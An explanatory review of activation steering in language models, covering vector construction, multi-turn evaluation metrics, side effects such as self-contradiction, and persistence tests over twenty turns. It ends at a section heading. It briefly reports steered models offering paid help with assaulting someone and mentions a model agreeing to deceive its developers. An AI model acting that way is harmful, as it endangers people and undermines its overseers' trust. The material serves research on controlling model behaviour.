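# Can activation steering control how a language model behaves across a whole conversation?

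## How steering works and what makes a behaviour conversation-level

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by editing the intermediate numbers the model computes as it produces each word. It leaves the weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the prompt (the input text) unchanged. Researchers have used it to make models more honest, less flattering, more likely to refuse requests, or fixated on weddings. They have mostly tested the results on single replies. But much of what people want from a chatbot only shows over several replies, such as whether it keeps to a correct answer when the user complains, or whether its tenth message contradicts its second.

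### From token to steering vector

Most current language models are transformers, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A transformer turns each token of the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much steering research uses. Each token position has a running vector, called its residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so that result stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

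Positions exchange information through attention. For each token, every attention layer computes a key, which governs how strongly later tokens draw on that position, and a value, which is the information they draw from it. Neither changes afterwards, so the model stores both in the key-value cache and reuses them when it generates later tokens, instead of reprocessing the whole conversation each time.

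Activations, the general name for these intermediate vectors, are easy to edit because the residual stream is a sum, and a sum will take one more term. To find a useful term, an experimenter collects examples with some behaviour and examples without it, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

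This is a mean-difference vector, the most common kind of steering vector. During generation, the experimenter replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

In a toy model with two numbers per token, suppose two honest examples give activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2), and two dishonest ones give (1, −1) and (−1, −3), which average (0, −2). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), and its length is 5. An activation's projection is how far it lies along the steering vector's direction. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors, adding the results and dividing by 5. The honest average has a projection of 3.4 and the dishonest average −1.6. A new token has activation h = (1, −2), with a projection of −1. Steering with α =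 1 moves it to (4, 2), with a projection of 4, close to the honest examples. Steering with α = 3 moves it to (10, 10), with a projection of 14, which is far outside the range of the examples and gives the layers above an input they never normally receive.

Adding a fixed vector pushes every token equally, however much of the behaviour is already there. In the same example, a token already at the honest average, (3, 2), gets the full push at α = 1, and its projection ends up at 8.4. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) names this as a major limitation of the method. One remedy is to set the projection to a chosen level instead of adding to it. Another is conditional steering, which edits a token only when its projection falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

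The recipe dates from 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) took the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, "Love" and "Hate", scaled it, and added it to the residual stream. The model then continued an opening about hating someone as a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small model, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to over 90%. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out a wider programme for both reading and controlling concepts such as honesty through a model's activations.

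Most later experiments start from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues described in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), often cited as Rimsky et al. Each of their contrastive pairs is the same multiple-choice question ending in two different answer letters, one of which matches the behaviour. They averaged the difference in activations over many pairs and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B, adding the corrigibility vector with a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer (accepting correction or modification by humans) from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the flattering answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multipliers damaged the quality of open-ended text, so the researchers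 capped the strength.

In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe two routes by which a steering edit spreads beyond the layer where it is applied. It passes up through the remaining layers of the current token, and it affects later tokens, which attend to cached keys and values that those layers computed from the edited activations. If every new token is also steered, they suggest, small edits can compound into oversteering. They offer this as an intuition, and they are arguing for a rival method that edits the cache only once. Still, the architecture implies that a steered reply can influence the next one through both its text and the cache. If an experimenter discards the cache between turns and reprocesses the transcript without steering, only the text carries over.

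### What only a conversation can show

Some conversation-level behaviours are traits that the model has to show in every one of its turns (a turn is one message by one party). For example, a tutor who is patient for nine replies and contemptuous in the tenth has failed to be patient across the conversation. A judge can score each reply separately for such a trait, then check that every reply shows it.

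Consistency can only be judged by comparing turns. A model may recommend one treatment in its second reply and another in its sixth, and each reply may look fine on its own. Changing position isn't a fault in itself, since a good argument from the user should change the model's answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions. When the models had at first declined to pick an answer, they then moved to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rates, which reached 50%. The problem is that the two rates are so similar. A steering vector that only made a model more stubborn would presumably lower both, without making the model any better at telling a good suggestion from a bad one.

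Other conversation-level behaviours are outcomes of the whole exchange, such as the price two parties settle on, or a user consulting nobody else after a month of chats. Every message leading to a bad deal can be courteous and true, so it may be impossible to say which turn went wrong. Researchers also rarely steer for the outcome directly. They steer for something like warmth or firmness and hope the outcome follows, so they need to test separately whether it does.

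### Why a score per reply does not settle the matter

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that even single-turn evaluations of steering overstated its success. They recommended testing in open-ended contexts like those of real use, examining the probabilities behind the sampled words, using measures that allow comparison between behaviours, and comparing results with the unsteered model. In their first demonstration, which used a single question, they steered Llama 2 7B towards corrigibility and asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when given options A and B, but when asked without them, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

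In a second, contrasting example, steering towards short-sightedness appeared to fail because the model still wrote that it would wait a year for the better car. But the words "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 at the point where the model chose, so another random seed could have produced the opposite answer.

Pres and colleagues then took 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, had GPT-4 write one continuation that fitted the behaviour and one that opposed it, and measured how steering shifted the model's (renormalised) log-likelihood for each. On the quarter of samples where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, the corrigibility vector lowered the log-likelihood of the opposing continuations by 0.04, but also lowered that of the corrigible ones by 0.01. Inference-time intervention, a method that shifts selected attention heads towards truthfulness, did better,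 moving both log-likelihoods by 0.08 in the intended direction. The sycophancy vector produced a shift of only 0.01, but this was measured on true and false statements, so it is weak evidence about flattery. Pres and colleagues acknowledge a fair objection to all these results, which is that Llama might never have written GPT-4's sentences. Panickssery and colleagues did find that steering moved GPT-4's ratings of open-ended answers as intended. The vectors therefore have some effect on open-ended text, but a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to its size.

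Suppose the score per reply is accurate and steering makes a model honest in 95% of its replies. If replies were independent, the chance that all 20 in a conversation are honest would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with success rate p per step and no recovery from errors, the chance of an error-free run falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A fully honest conversation therefore becomes less likely than not at the fourteenth reply if the rate per reply is 95%, and at the sixty-ninth if it is 99%. A four-point gain that looks small when replies are scored singly allows a conversation about five times as long with the same chance of staying honest throughout.

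Replies aren't independent, however, so we can infer very little from the 95% figure about how many conversations are honest throughout. Suppose each conversation has twenty replies. 95% of replies are honest if one conversation in twenty is dishonest from start to finish and the rest are entirely honest, but also if every conversation contains exactly one dishonest reply. In the first case 95% of conversations are honest throughout, and in the second none are.

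So the way turns depend on each other matters. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and integers and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn. Most of the models were close to perfect on the first step, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers rewrote the history so that every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context itself reduces accuracy. Planting errors in the history reduced accuracy further, and more errors reduced it more. Larger models were no less prone to this effect of errors, but models that reason in writing before they answer did not show it.

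Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found a similar dependence in judgments, which are closer to character than sums are. He fixed a model's first answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then measured how far a Yes in place of a No shifted its answer to a different question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Across 22 open models and 3,600 question pairs, the first answer changed the second. Within each model, a single direction in the residual stream carried most of the effect. Erasing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, while erasing a random one left it largely intact. Steering also edits directions in the residual stream, so a vector meant for some other trait could in principle strengthen or weaken the influence of earlier answers by accident. The study used two-question exchanges with one-word answers, the first chosen by the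 experimenter, so it doesn't show what builds up over twenty turns.

Earlier turns can therefore help or hurt steering. A steered first reply becomes part of the context for the second and may help the behaviour persist, but an early failure may persist in the same way. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models repeat mistakes already in the context and that the damage grows with the number of turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), performance dropped by 39% on average when users revealed a task piece by piece over several turns. Most of the drop came from models becoming less reliable, with only a minor loss of ability, and models that went wrong did not recover.

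### Measuring a conversation

The simplest measure is a score for each turn, plotted against turn number. Other measures either summarise that curve or add information it lacks. For example, in three conversations of ten replies each, we could score a reply 1 if the model holds its position and 0 if it gives it up.

| Replies 1 to 10 | Average | Slope per turn | First failure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
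| 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0.8 | −0.10 | turn 9 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0.8 | +0.10 | turn 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 | 0.8 | 0 | turn 3 | 4 |

The average score doesn't distinguish these patterns. The slope separates the model that gives way late from the one that starts badly, but it rates the wavering model in the bottom row as perfectly stable. Counting reversals detects the wavering. Where a single lapse does the harm, researchers can use the first turn of failure, which work on sycophancy uses as a turn-of-flip score, or the lowest score in the conversation, which is the default in *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026). Where there is no right answer for the model to maintain, they can measure how far it moves from its starting point. *SPASM* (2026) asks the model the same probe questions as the conversation proceeds, measures how far each answer has moved from its baseline answer, and summarises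 the movement as the area under the curve.

None of these detects when a model gives the same good reply ten times. To detect that, experimenters need to measure repetition across turns, for example by counting reused sentences and repeated four-token sequences, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that each turn in a conversation depends on the turns before it, so the effective sample from a hundred conversations of twenty turns is smaller than 2,000, sometimes much smaller. Error bars that treat turns as independent observations will be too narrow.

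Assessing relations and outcomes requires reading the whole transcript, which is usually done by an LLM judge, a second language model that scores text against a rubric. Such judges do well on single replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), the judge and a human agreed on which reply was better in 74 of 80 comparisons. Whole conversations are harder to judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an agent that takes food orders over several turns, with humans reviewing every transcript. The agent's built-in judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that the humans confirmed. It detected invented statistics and replies in the wrong language but missed faults that depended on the course of the exchange, such as what was in the cart. The more turns a problem spanned, the more often the judge missed it. Its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation,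 so a better rubric might have caught more. But *SKG-Eval* (2026) reports a similar weakness on other conversations: judges reward local fluency and may under-penalise contradictions several turns apart. Length can also inflate scores. In *CIRCLED* (2026), a collection of dialogues about image search, longer sessions tended to get higher marks for naturalness.

Scoring each turn separately is sometimes good enough. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) scored chats both turn by turn and as a whole, and the average turn score closely tracked the whole-conversation score. But the paper acknowledges that scoring turns separately can't capture how earlier context changes the meaning of a later reply. This method therefore can't detect when a reply contradicts an earlier one.

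### Why prompting is the comparison to beat

A developer who wants a patient chatbot can also write "be patient" in the system prompt, the instruction at the start of a conversation. This needs no access to the model's internals and often works about as well as steering. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 13B, a prompt alone raised the score for corrigible answers from 0.57 to 0.79, close to the 0.83 from steering alone. For short-sighted choices, the prompt scored 0.81 and steering 0.66. Combining the two raised the scores to 0.93 for corrigible answers and 0.94 for short-sighted choices. If steering has an advantage in long conversations, it should be persistence, because steering is applied at full strength at every token, while the prompt gets further away as the conversation grows.

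The classic evidence that prompts lose their effect over a conversation comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French. After eight rounds, they went back through the conversation and, at each round, replaced the other party's message with a fixed probe question. A short program, rather than a judge, then checked whether the answer still followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instructions and even began to follow its partner's. They also saw drift in GPT-3.5.

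Li and colleagues propose attention decay as the explanation for the drift. In a smaller Llama 2 model, they found that the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply but fell sharply from one turn to the next. Their plot covers one attention head over 12 conversations, and they describe the link between attention decay and drift as a co-occurrence that suggests a hypothesis. They also forced the model to attend more to the prompt, which improved stability but somewhat reduced its general ability. This result fits the hypothesis, but extra attention to the prompt might reduce drift whatever its cause.

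Both models are now several generations old, but newer models show the effect too. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, 14 of them by the student, and four LLM judges rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It fell fastest at the start, by roughly 8 points between the first two of seven checkpoints and about 2.4 per checkpoint after that. Some of the decline may come from changes of topic, since the judges saw only four messages at a time and a student who has moved on to other subjects gives them less to rate.

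Repeating the full persona text slowed the later decline by 35 to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27%. Instructions that another model wrote to correct specific lapses slowed it by 87%, although that model used the same judges' ratings that served as the final measure. None of these methods stopped the decline completely. A prompt given only at the start is therefore a weak baseline for steering by the later turns, and a fair test would include a prompt that is renewed during the conversation.

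How far a model drifts from its prompt also depends on the model and the subject. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 kept to a word limit throughout, while Llama-3.1-8B broke it on the second and third turns and recovered after one reminder. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked models with no system prompt, found only slight drift from their default character in conversations about coding and writing, and more in those about therapy and philosophy. Steering can weaken too, as the learned method in *DIAL* (2026) did over ten turns. But in a test on Qwen3-8B in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the system prompt's score fell from 91% to 71% over twenty turns, and by then the paper's own steering method had overtaken it.

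## What steering does to the rest of a reply

Steering can also change parts of a reply unrelated to the target behaviour, and those changes can carry over into later turns. Researchers have usually checked for these side effects with one overall score, often perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity can miss problems such as contradictions in a fluent reply.

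Adarsh, Huang and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen looked for side effects in the text of steered replies in *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026). They steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) with mean-difference vectors for 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth, preferring immediate rewards and condoning physical force. Their 8,284 questions each came with two opposing answers. They steered each model at eight strengths, four towards the behaviour and four away from it, and compared every steered reply with the unsteered reply to the same question.

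### From 1,028 differences to 15 dimensions

The researchers drew the dimensions they measured from the replies rather than choosing them in advance. They showed an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 288 pairs of steered and unsteered replies and asked it to list the ways each pair differed. It produced 1,028 candidates, many of them duplicates. One person merged the synonyms and dropped the rare ones, which left 26 dimensions. The judge then scored each reply on every dimension as 0 (absent), 1 (moderately present) or 2 (strongly present).

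To check the judge, a human scored 120 pairs on all 26 dimensions. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the human and the judge agreed on the direction of each change. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They kept the 12 dimensions that reached 0.41. Ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor were too rare in the sample for kappa to be reliable, so for these they used PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for rare categories, and kept all three.

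| Dimension | A high score means that the text... | Agreement on direction | Agreement on the 0–2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | addresses the reader's own situation | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Self-referentiality | talks about the speaker or system | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Alternative options | suggests a different course of action | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Claim supported by evidence | cites facts, sources or authorities | 0.54 | 0.61 |
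| Dialogic approach | leaves room for other views | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Evaluative language | calls things good or bad | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning depth | explains why, in several steps | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Repetition | repeats itself without adding anything | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Formality | reads like professional writing | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Contextualization | helps the reader interpret what it says | 0.42 | 0.33 |
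| Terminology use | uses technical vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Emotional tone | expresses feeling | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguity | has no single clear meaning | 0.88 (PABAK) | 0.93 (PABAK) |
| Contradiction | makes claims that can't all be true | 0.88 (PABAK) | 0.93 (PABAK) |
| Metaphors | uses words figuratively | 0.86 (PABAK) | 0.91 (PABAK) |

The mean kappa for direction on the first 12 dimensions is 0.48. If two raters would agree on half the pairs by chance, a kappa of 0.48 means they agree on about 74% of them. That is too low to trust the judge on any single reply. Low agreement matters less for averages over many replies, because random scoring errors tend to hide a real difference and rarely create a consistent one. A systematic bias, such as calling any odd-sounding text ambiguous, would be more serious. The 0.48 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same 120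 pairs to choose the dimensions and to report the agreement. And with only one human rater, we don't know how well two people would have agreed.

The high figures for the three rare dimensions are weaker evidence than they look. Fewer than 15% of the pairs (at most 17) contained any contradiction, so a judge that never detected one would have matched the human on most of the sample. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends reporting agreement separately for each category for this reason. In its data, agreement between examiners was 94% on the common verdict and 22% on the rare one. The Copenhagen check shows that the judge rarely raised false alarms about contradiction, but it provides little evidence about whether the judge found the same contradictions as the human.

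### What changed under steering

Adarsh and colleagues tested each combination of model, behaviour and dimension separately, and 424 of the 495 tests (86%) showed a significant change. Each test used so many pairs that even a small shift can be significant, so the direction and consistency of the changes are more informative than their significance.

Steering significantly increased ambiguity in 94% of the tests for it, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%. The average effect sizes were about 0.80, 0.75 and 0.37, where 1 would mean that every pair that changed did so in the same direction. Steering therefore made an uncommon fault more common for nearly every behaviour in all three models.

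Other dimensions varied more. Formality fell in 46% of tests and rose in 30%, and support by evidence fell in 49% and rose in 33%. Repetition rose in 61%, mostly in Qwen and Gemma. Reasoning became deeper in Qwen and shallower in Llama and Gemma, so a developer can't assume that a side effect found in one model will appear in another. Perplexity reflected little of this, and its highest correlation with any dimension was 0.38, for contextualization in Qwen.

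Some of these changes may come from the behaviour itself, whatever method produces it. A model that agrees to deceive its developers will presumably write less formally than one that politely declines. To separate the effects of the behaviour from those of steering, the researchers would have needed to produce the same behaviours with a prompt, and prompts have side effects too. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a judge rated replies from models asked to be concise as more expert than neutral replies only 26% of the time. The rise in contradiction is harder to attribute to the behaviour itself, because it occurred for almost all the behaviours even though each test mixed replies steered towards the behaviour with replies steered away from it.

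### Why contradiction matters for consistency

In one example, a user asked Qwen for help with a paid plan to kick a friend's ex-boyfriend. The steered model answered that it could help with anything for money, then added a note calling its own response unethical. In another, it denied having little regard for rules, conceded that breaking them is sometimes necessary, then apologised and said that as an AI it had no opinions. Both replies seem to combine the steered answer with the model's usual one.

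McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found a more explicit version of this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered models towards topics unrelated to the question, such as body positions during a question about probability. In 7.4% of steered replies, Llama-3.3-70B stopped with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and began again. The new attempt was better in about half of those replies. None of 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which the Copenhagen team also used, the rate was at most 1.2%, so explicit restarts probably explain little of the contradiction there. Restarts could matter more in larger models, but McKenzie and colleagues tested only one large model and can't say whether its size was the reason.

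They also gave the 70B model the beginning of an off-topic reply and let it continue without steering. It corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% when steering was on. So the model was mostly reacting to the text already in its reply. Similarly, a model might retract a steered reply in a later turn once steering is weakened or switched off.

Suppose a developer steers a model to keep its position when users push back. If the model's first reply both accepts and rejects a claim, it has no single position to keep, and any later reply will contradict part of the first. A test that records only which option the model picks on each turn could still give the conversation a perfect score. Both positions also remain in the transcript, and Armstrong's two-question experiments showed that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones.

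Unsteered models also contradict themselves. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, found self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT produced at the time. To measure whether steering improves consistency, researchers would therefore need to count contradictions with and without steering, both within and between replies.

The size of the effect in ordinary conversation is uncertain. The Copenhagen study used single replies to binary questions, many of which asked the model to name an option and then explain it. In that format, steering can easily change the option without changing the explanation. In open conversation, the model's answer and explanation might conflict less often, or the conflict might appear several turns later.

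### Repairing the damage with a second vector

Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo side effects with more steering. For formality, for example, they made a mean-difference vector from unsteered replies that the judge had scored 2 and 0. They then added this dimension vector, v_d, alongside the behaviour vector, v_b:

h → h + αv_b ± k|α|v_d

The sign is plus if steering removed the quality and minus if steering introduced it. The correction is proportional to the size of α, so it grows with the main steering and is zero when steering is off.

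They tried three variants. The first adds both vectors at the same layer, as in the formula, and the second adds the correction at a different layer. The third uses the same layer but first removes the part of v_d that lies along v_b, so that the correction doesn't also affect the behaviour. If v_b is (3, 4) and v_d is (5, 0), the overlapping part is (1.8, 2.4), which leaves a correction of (3.2, −2.4) at right angles to v_b. All three worked about equally well. One likely reason is that the two kinds of vector barely overlapped at the middle layers, where the researchers applied them, so there was little to remove.

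The repair returned the judge's score to its unsteered value in 78% of 11,833 cases. It worked best for evaluative language (93%) and worst for repetition (48%). Removing a quality succeeded more often than restoring one, especially for reasoning depth, where removal succeeded 96% of the time and restoration 63%.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers attempted repairs only where steering had moved a score all the way from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 0. For each reply, they raised k step by step until the judge's score matched the unsteered reply's score, and they counted the best of the three variants for each combination of model, dimension and direction. A deployed chatbot has no unsteered reply to compare with, so its developer would have to choose k in advance. Success also depends on the judge's 0–2 scores. The judge agreed with the human less well on these scores than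 on direction for five of the six repaired dimensions.

About 93% of successful repairs kept the steered preference, meaning the model still scored the same one of the two answers higher. Combined with the repair rate, this means at most about 72% of all cases were both repaired and still steered. Adding formality to Qwen gave the worst result, reversing the preference in 39% of successful repairs. The researchers also read 484 successful repairs and found that 74% had no defects and 16% repeated themselves. There is no matching count for the replies before repair, so it is unclear how many of these defects the second vector caused.

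The researchers did not try to repair contradiction or ambiguity. Their method needs more than 200 unsteered replies with a score of 2, and unsteered replies are rarely contradictory. There were also too few repetitive unsteered replies, so they built the repetition vector from steered ones, which they suggest is why it worked so badly. A vector against contradiction might do no better. They also corrected only one dimension at a time, but a steered reply may need several corrections at once.

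A second vector can also interfere more than the 93% suggests. Cho and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B to be concise, then added a vector to restore the expertise that the prompt had suppressed. Against neutral replies, the win rate for expertise rose from 0.28 to 0.66, but the win rate for concision fell from 0.81 to 0.37. Asking for both qualities in the prompt did slightly better on both, at 0.71 and 0.48. Other pairs did not conflict, and adding empathy to a curious model even made it seem more curious. The Copenhagen test checked only which of two answers the model preferred, and a model can give either answer formally or casually. Expertise and concision can conflict because both affect the wording of the same reply, as firmness and warmth might when a chatbot has to turn down a request.

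### Longer text and the comparison with prompting

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested mean-difference vectors on longer free text. They steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarized chat messages in up to 50 tokens, news articles in up to 150 and scientific papers in up to 300. The vectors targeted topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. Steering at moderate strengths worked well for every target except toxicity.

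As steering strength increased, quality declined in two stages. First the models invented facts that suited the steering vector, such as happy events that the source article never mentioned. Then they began repeating themselves. In one test of readability steering, an LLM judge rated faithfulness to the source at 0.93 without steering, 0.92 at strength 1 and 0.69 at strength 2. Fluency fell faster, from 0.98 to 0.93 to 0.45.

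They also counted contradictions between news summaries and their sources, using 25 summaries per setting. Llama-3.2-1B made 4 without steering, 10 when steered towards negative sentiment and 9 when steered towards positive sentiment. Llama-3.1-8B made 1, 3 and 4 in the same settings. These counts are small, but they suggest a second risk for consistency. A model steered to be cheerful might misreport earlier turns of a conversation, as these models misreported the news.

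Braun and colleagues found that steering one of the four properties they measured had little effect on the others, except that steering for toxicity also made the summaries more negative. This seems to conflict with the Copenhagen result, but they measured broad properties and did not score ambiguity or self-contradiction directly. In one of their examples, the 1B model was steered towards positive sentiment and contradicted itself, writing in a single sentence that an airline had continued to fly over Ukraine and had decided not to. The source article also limits what a summary can say, while a question about what the model would do leaves it much freer.

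Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, but it gave weaker control than steering in small models and similar control in larger ones. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. On average, any activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a good prompt also had larger side effects. Mean-difference steering did poorly. On the 2B model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.26 on the same scale, while the prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered fluency by only 0.01. When the questions were in other languages, steering still raised the concept score by 0.31, but the loss of fluency grew to 0.58. The target behaviour can therefore look stable in a new setting while the text around it gets worse. Yang and colleagues did not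 test whether a long conversation has the same effect.

Developers can reduce the damage by steering less. Braun and colleagues tried conditional steering, which skipped tokens already further along the vector than the average positive example. This preserved more text quality but weakened control. Combining steering with a prompt gave a better trade-off. In Gemma 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to produce the same shift.

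## Whether a steered concept survives ten or twenty turns

If a developer leaves steering on for a whole conversation, the steered behaviour may disappear anyway (fading), or it may persist while the text deteriorates (degeneration). In two tests from October 2026, steering stayed on for ten and twenty turns, and between them the tests showed both problems. They measured a simple behaviour, whether replies kept bringing up a given concept, such as islands or mathematics.

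### Taking the topic out of a steering vector

A mean-difference vector contains every average difference between two groups of examples, including accidental ones. If the examples of formal writing are mostly about law, the vector will push the model towards law as well as formality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* describes contrastive covariance steering, a way to remove these accidental differences.

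The method needs examples of many concepts, and the conversation test used 50. The researchers average the activations for each concept, then average those averages to get a common centre. The target concept's displacement is its own average minus this centre. Next they look for directions along which the target's examples lie far from the centre while the other concepts' examples stay close to it. They score each direction u like this:

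score(u) = (mean squared projection of the target's examples) − r × (mean squared projection of the other concepts' examples)

All projections start from the common centre, and r sets how heavily the other concepts count. A standard matrix calculation finds the best few directions without training. The steering vector is the part of the displacement that lies along those directions.

For example, suppose activations have two numbers, one for islands and one for travel writing, and most of the island examples come from travel blogs. The island examples' average is displaced by (2, 2), and each number varies independently around that average with a variance of 1. The other concepts' examples have a mean squared value of 1 for islands and 7 for travel writing, with no correlation, since only some of them are travel writing. With r = 1, the direction (2, 1) has the maximum score of 6, while the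 direction of the displacement scores 5. The part of (2, 2) along (2, 1) is (2.4, 1.2), so the vector pushes half as hard towards travel writing as towards islands. Raising r to 2.5 gives a vector of about (2.4, 0.6).

The researchers tested whether this works by deliberately skewing the topics of their examples. For ten concepts, they built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% came from a single topic. They scored the steered replies from 0 to 2, combining concept, fluency and relevance to the request. The displacement alone scored 0.57 with the natural mix but 0.31 with the skewed examples. The filtered vector scored 0.54 with the skewed examples, which was 88% of its score with the natural mix, although the method had no topic labels.

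### Twenty turns of follow-up questions

For the conversation test, the researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts: textures, pharmaceutical regulation, negative reviews of art, mathematics, and islands and other places. They began six conversations per concept with an ordinary request, then asked a fixed series of 19 follow-up questions. The follow-ups named no subject, so their meaning depended on the earlier turns. Replies were limited to 300 tokens. The researchers chose each method's settings using only its first-turn results.

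An LLM judge rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three. Linear-AcT is a rival method that shifts and rescales each number in an activation, at several layers, to make the activation resemble those from examples of the concept.

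| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Mean-difference vector | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

With mean-difference steering, the share of replies containing the concept stayed at about half throughout the conversation, but the model fell into repetition loops. With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but gradually lost the concept. Contrastive covariance steering did much better than mean-difference steering, but its replies also became less fluent, so it may only slow the same decline.

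Steering scored higher than the system prompt, 80% to 71%. Each figure comes from 90 replies in 30 conversations. If we count each conversation as one observation, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The prompt was also a single line asking the model to work the concept into its responses, and the researchers did not repeat it.

Even at the start, only 36% of the mean-difference vector's replies passed. In the single-reply experiments, its best strength for four of these five concepts was 0.9 or 1, making the added vector about as long as the activation itself. The new method needed only 0.5 to 0.7. A strength chosen on the first turn may still cause loops later, so the collapse may be due as much to the steering strength as to the topic and style mixed into the vector. Comparing the two vectors at strengths that give equal fluency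 on the first turn would help separate these explanations.

The researchers also made loops more likely by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, without a repetition penalty (an adjustment that makes recently used tokens less probable). Once repeating a sentence is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding will repeat it. A chatbot that samples tokens at random according to their probabilities might stop repeating itself.

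The test was also lenient, so it could have missed problems. A concept score of 1 covers a minimal or awkward mention, so the concept could weaken from 2 to 1 without affecting the results. The judge rated the fluency of each reply separately, so a reply that copied the previous one could still pass. After the first turn, the judge did not rate whether replies answered the question. In one of the single-reply examples, a user asked about quarterly profits while Linear-AcT steered the model towards accountability. The model wrote fluently about personal responsibility and society but ignored the profits, and its reply would have passed the conversation test. When people compared single replies, they found those from contrastive covariance steering less relevant than the unsteered ones for 41% of requests.

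### How steering can build up in the cache

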